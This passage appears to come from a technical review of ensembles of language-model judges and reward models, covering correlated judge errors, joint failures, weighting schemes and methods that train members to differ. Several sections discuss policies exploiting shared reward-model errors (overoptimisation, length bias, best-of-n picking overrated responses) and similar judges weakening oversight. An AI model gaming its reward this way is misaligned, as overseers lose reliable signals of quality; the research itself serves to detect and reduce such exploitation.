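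Judges tend to overlook mistakes that resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge, without an answer key, the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the more of its answers the judge accepted, even after controlling for the model's accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

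Afrin and Shihab remove independent noise by the method described earlier, which measures the two members' errors against separate references. If the references' own errors are η₁ and η₂, the product is

(eᵢ − η₁)(eⱼ − η₂) = eᵢeⱼ − eᵢη₂ − eⱼη₁ + η₁η₂.

The last three terms average to zero, leaving the true covariance, if the references' errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with the members' errors and with each other. Using the same member twice gives its true variance, and dividing the covariance by this variance gives ρ.

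In a simulation with four members at ρ = 0.5, the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625. Estimating this variance with a single reference whose noise variance was 1 gave 1.626, while using two such references gave 0.623.

Finding two suitable references is harder. Afrin and Shihab recommend sources of different kinds, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. They tested two reward models as references, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were quality plus independent noise, the correlation couldn't be negative, so the method's assumptions fail on those prompts.

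Estimating the variance precisely also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate was 0.017, but a guaranteed upper limit on the variance had to allow 0.61 for sampling error. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking this allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Language models as judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a much better reference, the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Nine language models from seven companies judged 1,000 items from each of three tests of inference. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. The models also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, picking the better of two responses as a reward model would. For those items, the reference was RewardBench's own labels.

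Kohli recorded each judge as right or wrong on every item and correlated these records between judges:

| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective number of judges (of nine) | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

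The panel barely beat the best judge on MNLI and did worse than it on the other three tests. But the average judge was right on only 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel's vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

Using judges from different companies helped little. On MNLI, pairs of judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46, while changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference.

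Some correlation is unavoidable because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, which gives a way to estimate this correlation. The ten labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the test, which implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The draws for each item are independent, so this correlation comes only from people disagreeing more on some items than on others. The language models' correlations on the same tests were two to five times as high. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

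Agreement among these judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When all nine gave the same verdict on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time.

### Accurate models make more similar mistakes

The largest comparison covers language models answering multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

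This statistic isn't the error correlation, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. It is also uninformative when judges choose between two responses, since two wrong judges always make the same choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because unrelated models can agree more often than chance. If 80% of all wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option and 10% to each of two others, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline, the rate at which wrong answers drawn from models outside the ensemble agree. Shared mistakes harm an ensemble whatever their cause, but this baseline helps to separate mistakes that most models make from those specific to the ensemble.

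Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward model does. They subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because the same noise in the human ratings affects every model's differences.

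On all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Let A be the chance that two models pick the same option if each chooses according to its stated probabilities, and let C be the chance that independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Their measure is

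(A − C)/(1 − C),

which is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would and 1 for identical, fully confident models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of the benchmarks they used.

One explanation is that better training first removes the mistakes specific to one model and leaves those that all models share. Wrong labels in the benchmark could produce the same trend. Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of response pairs are wrong, and two judges make independent mistakes. If each judge truly errs on 30% of pairs, their measured error correlation is 0.02. If each errs on only 5%, it is 0.33, because wrong labels now account for over a third of the recorded errors, and both judges are nearly always marked wrong on those pairs. A few bad labels can therefore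 make the errors of accurate models look much more correlated than they are.

Bad labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the errors that reward models share on RewardBench. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 50 of the items that its ten best reward models most often got wrong and collected three new human judgements for each. The majority judgement matched RewardBench's label on 98% of the items, so nearly all of these were real reward model errors.

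### When every model fails

The error correlation describes pairs of models, and it does not determine how often a whole ensemble fails together. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for any group of three or more. Here is an example with three models that are each wrong half the time:

| Pattern of errors | Correlation between any two | All three wrong | Majority vote right |
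|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| One or three models wrong, all four patterns equally likely | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| None or two models wrong, all four patterns equally likely | 0 | 0% | 25% |

If a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average of the three verdicts has the same variance in every row, because variance depends only on pairs of verdicts. The effective number is three in every row, but the accuracy of a vote ranges from 25% to 75%.

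Chen then measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions with open-ended answers, every model was wrong on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A simpler version was accurate for pairs of language models, but all 67 failed together about 2.5 times as often as it predicted. The gap should therefore be smaller for an ensemble of five, though its exact size is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures.

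Question format also affects how often all models fail together. On a multiple-choice science test, at least one of the 52 models with complete results got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five language models grade the free-text answers, every model got the same 10 wrong. With options, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess right.

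These experiments involve models answering questions, but the same limit applies to reward models. If every member scores the worse of two responses higher, so does any average of their scores with positive weights. Two ensembles with the same ρ could differ greatly in how many responses all their members overrate, and best-of-n tends to select such responses.

### Weighting judges and modelling shared causes

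Kohli tested whether weighting the judges could recover accuracy that plain averaging and voting lose when errors are correlated. On MNLI, the judges' majority vote was 72% accurate, while independent judges with the same error rates would reach 94%. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the corresponding gap on any of the four tests. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

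Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify the causes of shared error. Their method, *CARE*, assumes each judge's score reflects quality and a few hidden influences, such as a bias toward longer answers. If all of these are normally distributed, the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix can be written as S − L. S describes direct links between particular judges and is mostly zeros. L describes the effects of quality and the hidden influences, and has low rank because there are few of them. *CARE* estimates both matrices from the scores, takes the strongest pattern in L to be quality, and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that pattern.

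This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal shared error, because *CARE* also assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If a shared preference for length affected their scores more than quality did, *CARE* would mistake length for quality. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which shared influence is quality.

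Tests of the method used 11 to 20 language models as judges. On six datasets of numerical ratings, its average absolute error was 5% to 33% lower than the plain mean's. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority voting on one dataset. On that dataset, the method's error was 9% lower than the plain mean's. On all six datasets of classifications and preferences, a variant designed for such data was 1 to 13 percentage points more accurate than the mean. The original version did worse than the mean on three of the six.

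Zhao and colleagues also measured shared error directly, using answers with added emojis and formatting but unchanged content. Judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. The additions moved the plain mean by 0.51 points on average and the *CARE* score by 0.38, so *CARE* removed about a quarter of this error.

The method has not yet helped with reward models. When Afrin and Shihab applied the original version to their five models, it found a correct answer on 11 of the 120 problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean. A difference of one problem is too small to show which is better, and five models may be too few for the method to separate quality from other shared influences.

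### What developers have disclosed

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, takes all its rewards from one open reward model with 8 billion parameters, rather than averaging several, and subtracts a penalty for length.

*BaseReward* (2025) combines reward models but compares the ensembles only by their benchmark scores. The initial ensemble used models that score both text and images, built on two different pretrained networks. Adding a third network trained only on text raised the average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. The paper attributes the gain to greater diversity, but the text-only model may have helped by being more accurate on those benchmarks rather than by making different mistakes.

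## Experiments that train the members to differ

A developer with only one pretrained network and one set of preference data can still train the members to make different mistakes. One way is to train each member on a bootstrap sample or a separate share of the data, which gives each member less to learn from. Other methods add a term to the loss that favours disagreement, or train the members to differ on unlabelled responses. These methods can all lower the error correlation ρ, but they tend to raise each member's error, so the ensemble doesn't always improve.

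### What a lower correlation is worth

Suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. The variance of their mean's error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. If a new training method lowers the correlation to 0.6 and changes each model's error variance to v, the mean's error variance becomes (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6)v = 0.68v. The method therefore reduces the error of the mean only if v is below 0.84/0.68 ≈ 1.235, so each model's error variance must rise by less than about 24%, or its root-mean-square error by less than about 11%. The limit on the rise in variance is 12.5% for two models and about 33% for a very large ensemble.

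| Training | Error variance of a member | ρ | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| More varied, equally accurate | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| More varied, less accurate | 1.24 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary, with random noise added to every score | 1.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the developer adds independent noise with a variance of 1/3 to each model's scores. Disagreement more than doubles and ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the ensemble gets worse because the shared error is unchanged and averaging removes only part of the added noise. Disagreement can also rise without any change in ρ if the members' shared and member-specific errors grow by the same factor.

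So more disagreement doesn't establish that ρ has fallen, and even if it has, the ensemble's error may not have fallen. Most of the experiments below measured disagreement or the ensemble's accuracy, but not error correlation.

### Training the members on the error of their mean

Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao described in *Ensemble Learning via Negative Correlation* (1999), trains all the members at the same time and adds a penalty to each one's loss. Let q be the target quality of a response, sᵢ member i's score and m the ensemble mean. The penalty for member i is

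(sᵢ − m) × [sum of (sⱼ − m) over the other members].

Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the bracket equals −(sᵢ − m) and the penalty is just −(sᵢ − m)². It falls as the member moves away from the mean. Apart from a constant factor, member i then minimises

(sᵢ − q)² − β(sᵢ − m)²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this loss over the members is their average squared error minus β times their disagreement. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, that equals

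(1 − β) × (members' average squared error) + β × (squared error of the mean).

At β = 0 the members train independently. At β = 1 only the error of the mean counts, so the ensemble trains as one large network whose last step is an average. Every member then gets the same correction, proportional to m − q. If two members score a response 2 and 12 and its target quality is 7, neither gets a correction, although both are wrong by 5. Between these extremes, each member trains as if its target had moved from q to q + β(sᵢ − m), so a member that scores above the mean gets a higher target. Above β = 1, two members can lower the loss without limit by moving their scores in opposite directions.

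Later researchers extended the method to deep networks. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) applies it to networks that predict numbers, and argues that more varied members allow errors to cancel on test data. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (2020) extends it to any twice-differentiable loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss. For reward models at β = 1, the loss on a pair is −log σ of the members' average score gap. Two members with gaps of +12 and −8 therefore have the same loss as two members with gaps of +2, even though the member with the −8 gap strongly prefers the wrong response.

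*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found that training the members on the error of their mean works badly, even though the mean is what the developer will use. It compared independent training (β = 0) with joint training (β = 1) on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using eight network designs and ensembles of 3 to 10 networks. Independent training was more accurate in every comparison, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five small SqueezeNet networks reached 56.3% accuracy with independent training and 42.7% with joint training. An earlier paper had reported good results from joint training, but other researchers later found that its successful versions had trained the members independently.

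The explanation that Jeffares and colleagues give is that members can shift their predictions in opposite directions, which raises disagreement but leaves the mean unchanged. They call this learner collusion. The shifts cancel on the training examples, but they may not cancel on new ones. They looked for signs of it in ensembles trained on four regression datasets:

- As β approached 1, disagreement on test data rose sharply, often to well above the squared error of the mean.
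- Near β = 1, about half of the disagreement typically came from constant offsets between the networks. Removing the offsets left the ensemble's predictions unchanged.
- Dropping some of the networks at random did far more damage near β = 1 than at lower settings.

On one of the four datasets, the ensemble's error hardly changed even though its members disagreed much more. In separate tests on image classification, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss than independent training did.

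Jeffares and colleagues measured disagreement and ensemble error. An error correlation computed from such results could be low even if the ensemble is less accurate than one whose members have smaller but highly correlated errors. For example, if five members' disagreement is four times the squared error of their mean prediction, their average squared error is five times that of the mean, as it would be if their errors were uncorrelated.

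Reward models can disagree even more easily, because each member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. A diversity term for reward models should therefore use the differences between responses' scores, or the scores after subtracting each member's average for the prompt.

Weaker settings do less harm. Jeffares and colleagues saw collusion mainly as β approached 1, and suggest that partial joint training may be worth pursuing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried weaker settings on ImageNet with a diversity term that gives the same loss. Both teams used a network design called ResNet-18, with three networks per ensemble in Abe and colleagues' experiment and five in Jeffares and colleagues':

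| β | Accuracy, three networks | Accuracy, five networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | not tested |
| 0.9 | 70.2% | not tested |
| 1 | not tested | 62.7% |

The teams trained their networks differently, so only the changes within a column are comparable. No setting above zero improved on independent training.

### Small networks gain and large classifiers usually lose

The ImageNet runs were part of a much larger experiment, in which Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets. They used four ways of measuring disagreement, one of which they had introduced in a 2022 workshop paper, and added each to the loss so as to encourage or discourage it. The effect depended on the size of the networks:

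| Networks | Encouraging disagreement | Discouraging disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Improved 73% of 86 ensembles | Worsened 56% of 82 ensembles |
| Large | Worsened 61% of 134 ensembles, with no clear change in another 29% | Left 74% of 149 ensembles as good or better |

Their explanation is based on the fact that large classifiers make many confident, correct predictions. Suppose four networks each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. They can disagree more only if at least one of them becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.89 and the ensemble's log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Encouraging disagreement would help if it affected only the images that the ensemble gets wrong, but those images can't be identified in advance during training. Abe and colleagues found that much of the added disagreement fell on test images that an ordinary ensemble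 already classified correctly. Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so encouraging them to disagree can do less harm.

This account also implies that training members to differ should help large networks in regression, where predictions have no upper limit, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues report that such training could benefit large networks trained with squared error. It also did less harm to large classifiers when their training discouraged extreme confidence.

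Reward ensembles usually average scores, which have no upper limit either, so this objection is weaker for them. Abe and colleagues averaged probabilities and note that their explanation may not hold for ensembles that average raw scores. But unlimited scores also make it easy for members to shift in opposite directions, and Jeffares and colleagues found their clearest evidence of collusion in regression. A moderate diversity term might therefore help reward models even though it harms image classifiers, but neither team tested this.

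A developer can also get varied members without losing accuracy by combining different network designs that perform about equally well. Abe and colleagues built 1,050 such ensembles for CIFAR10, a set of small images, and 427 for ImageNet. At the same average member accuracy, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one design. But the best ensembles came from the most accurate networks, which disagreed very little. Choosing less accurate networks for variety hurt performance more than the added variety helped. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a larger reward model helped more than an ensemble of smaller ones. A comparison between a varied and a uniform ensemble should therefore hold the members' accuracy fixed.

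Abe and colleagues measured disagreement and ensemble performance in these experiments, so the results show more clearly that diversity hurt performance than how it affected error correlation.

### Reward models with separate adapters

Some teams save memory by giving each member its own adapter instead of its own network. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a network's weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536. The members share W and differ only in their adapters and scoring layers.

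Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random starting weights alone didn't make the adapters' disagreement a good enough sign of uncertainty, so they added a term to the loss that pushes the adapters apart. They stacked the five members' A matrices into one matrix. This matrix has the same rank as a single adapter if the five are identical, and five times that rank if all their rows are linearly independent.

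Rank is difficult to optimise directly, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that larger weights alone don't raise the term. Training favours a larger ratio. For two rank-1 adapters with rows of equal length, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical, 1.37 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

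Perpendicular rows don't guarantee different errors. The score also depends on B, and two different directions in A can pick up the same feature of a response, such as its length. The term may also have little effect at first, because LoRA starts A with random numbers, and two random rows of 4,096 numbers are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.016. Its main effect may then be to keep the rows from lining up during training.

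Zhai and colleagues also apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the mean of the five scores, so their members train jointly, as in negative correlation learning with β = 1. Joint training allows the opposing shifts that Jeffares and colleagues described, and the diversity term can't prevent them because it doesn't act on scores.

The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each version ranked correctly. A gold reward model labelled the Reddit summaries, and people labelled the conversations:

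| Reward model | Reddit summaries, 330 million parameters | Conversation, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Five adapters | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Five adapters with the diversity term | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The diversity term made no difference on summaries and added one percentage point on conversation, which could easily be noise. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.496 to 0.485 on conversation. Both values are surprisingly large for models that are right about 70% of the time, so the small change is hard to interpret.

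Zhai and colleagues trained one policy against the ordinary adapters and one against the diverse adapters, and the clearest difference was in how much the adapters disagreed. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose rapidly as the policy's KL divergence went from 0 to 50, which made it hard to tell good responses in that range from the overoptimised ones between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually throughout, which makes it a better warning sign of overoptimisation.

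Averaging the diverse adapters' scores still led to significant overoptimisation on summaries. Subtracting a multiple of the adapters' disagreement from the average eliminated it across four seeds, as measured by the gold model. The diversity term may therefore have made the penalty more useful without making the mean safe to optimise. Zhai and colleagues didn't measure error correlation. Their full method beat ordinary training against a single reward model by a wide margin, but that comparison combines the effects of the ensemble, the diversity term and the penalty.

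*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* compares adapters with a simpler design and one that needs more computing resources. Each ensemble had three members built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama network. In the simplest design, the members shared the network and were separate only in their last layers. In the second, each member also had its own adapter, and in the third, each was a complete model. GPT-4 compared responses chosen by the ensemble, or written by a model trained with it, against those of an older model.

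Under best-of-n with up to 200 candidates, ensembles of complete models and ensembles of adapters did best. Under reinforcement learning, ensembles of adapters beat ensembles of separate last layers, while three complete models needed too much memory to run. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, policies trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and those trained with separate last layers scored 4.20 ± 0.10, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

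The paper suggests that sharing the whole network limits the members' diversity. This is plausible, but the two designs also used their training data differently. The ensemble with separate last layers was trained on noisy simulated preferences and human preferences together. For the adapter ensemble, the shared network was first trained on the simulated preferences, then the adapters and last layers were trained on the human ones. Training on human data last might have helped even a single model. The experiment measured only the quality of the final responses, so it doesn't show whether the adapters disagreed more or had less correlated errors.

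### Different questions and different votes

Members can also diverge because they train on different examples. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this without preference data. In self-rewarding reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question several times, and answers that match its most common answer earn a reward. If the model is confidently wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Tan and colleagues replaced the single model with an ensemble that votes on the answers, so the members are policies rather than trained reward models.

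In the main experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on separate halves of a set of mathematics questions. Both started from the same weights. The table tracks how much the two models' answers differed (measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when their answer probabilities are the same) and how much more accurate the joint vote was than the average member:

| Training completed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
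|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy gained by voting, in points | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Giving the models separate questions made them diverge quickly, and at first voting became more useful. But between 40% and 100% of training, the difference between their answers fell by only 14%, while the gain from voting fell by 58%. The models may have begun to make the same mistakes, or they may have had fewer mistakes left for a vote to correct. Measuring the error correlation would help distinguish these explanations.

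Tan and colleagues also varied the number of models while holding the total at 16 answers per question. With two, four and eight models, voting added 3.8, 4.5 and 5.1 points to the average member's accuracy, and the final accuracy on six mathematics tests was 37.5%, 37.6% and 37.2%. Voting gained more from the disagreement among eight models than between two, but each of the eight produced only two answers per question, which made its own estimate noisier. These two effects almost cancelled here, though the trade-off is the same as in the example with five reward models.

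Ensembles did better than a single model. On a set of arithmetic problems, rewarding the majority answer gave 57.4% accuracy with one model and 67.6% with an ensemble. The full method, which also adjusts the rewards and selects which answers to train on, reached 71.5%.

Because these problems have known answers, Tan and colleagues could measure the error in the rewards directly, and their full method reduced it. They also found that overrating answers does more damage than underrating them. When they corrected every reward a single model had wrongly given, final accuracy rose from 57.6% to 96.0%. Correcting every reward it had wrongly withheld raised accuracy only to 74.8%. An ensemble could therefore improve training a lot by removing a minority of the errors, if those are the ones that overrate bad answers.

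Differences between annotators can also make the members differ. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) trained reward models so that, when two responses are compared, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They did this without knowing who cast which vote. They trained the models one at a time, fitting each new one to what the earlier ones missed.

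Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the first model scores A higher. The ensemble's share for A is then 100%, 30 points too high, so the next model is trained to score B higher. If the two models get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ensemble matches the annotators exactly. The second model is useful for representing the minority's view. But if target quality is whatever most annotators prefer, its training has made it wrong about this pair.

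Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Two to four models were enough to match the annotators' votes better than any single model could if it had to cast its whole vote for one response. In the example above, a single model under that rule has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. The rule is strict, because an ordinary reward model can express a 70% preference through the gap between its scores. The gains from adding models levelled off at about six.

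Training also made the eight models rank responses differently, though less so on Reddit summaries than on the other three datasets. Halpern and colleagues intend each model to guide its own policy, and they measured how well the votes matched, not whether the average score was closer to a single standard of quality. Their method avoids imposing one annotator view on every member, but it doesn't show which view is right. A mistake that nearly all annotators make would still pass to nearly every model.

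### Disagreement on unlabelled responses

Changing the seed does little to change the errors that members make when they extrapolate in the same way. Suppose that in the preference data, the accurate answer is always also the longer one. A model could fit the data by rewarding accuracy, length or both. If networks learn length more easily, every seed may produce a model that rewards it. The members would then all rank the preference data correctly but overrate a long, inaccurate answer that a policy writes later.

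Two methods from 2022 address this with unlabelled examples from outside the training data. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, trains a first model normally. The next model fits the same labelled data but gets a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled examples. For a pair of responses, let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' probabilities that the first response is better. The added loss is

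−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where the expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models give opposite verdicts. If p₁ is 0.9, the loss is 1.71 when p₂ is also 0.9 and 0.20 when p₂ is 0.1.

DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains several output layers on one network. It pushes their predictions on the unlabelled examples towards statistical independence, while another loss term keeps each layer's overall mix of predictions reasonable. It then uses a few new labels to select one layer instead of averaging them.

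An invented example shows why the selection matters. Let a response's accuracy a and length l each be +1 or −1, and let target quality equal a. In the preference data, a and l always match. In new responses they are independent. Two reseeded models might both learn the score (a + l)/2, while a method like DivDis might produce one model that scores a and another that scores l. On the new responses:

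| Ensemble | Average squared error of the members | Covariance of their errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reseeded models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One model for accuracy, one for length | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second ensemble has more disagreement and no covariance between its members' errors, but its mean makes exactly the same errors as the first ensemble's mean. The disagreement does make the problem visible, because the models rank a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one differently. One reliable label on that pair shows which model to keep, and that model has no error.

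Cautious scoring rules, such as taking the minimum, can also use this disagreement. If answers can grow without limit, a policy can keep raising the mean of the two scores by writing longer ones, but it can't raise the minimum above the accuracy score. The two reseeded models give equal scores, so taking the minimum is the same as taking the mean and gives no protection.

The approach depends heavily on which unlabelled responses are used. If the longer answers in that set are also the more accurate ones, the members have no examples on which accuracy and length conflict. The policy's own outputs are a natural choice because overoptimisation happens on them, but they change as the policy trains, so the developer would have to keep updating the members. The members might also differ over something irrelevant, such as punctuation, while all of them still reward length. Forcing two members to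 disagree also makes one of them wrong on any pair where one response is clearly better.

Abe and colleagues list *Agree to Disagree* among the papers that report gains for small networks. They found no consistent benefit for large networks in the literature on encouraging diversity, except where researchers had additional training data. Evidence from reinforcement learning is more favourable. An and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of networks in their robot-control experiments. They cut the number to about a tenth by adding a term that makes the members' predictions change in different directions as the action moves away from a recorded one. They took the minimum of the predictions, so the benefit came from penalising unfamiliar actions and not from a more accurate mean.
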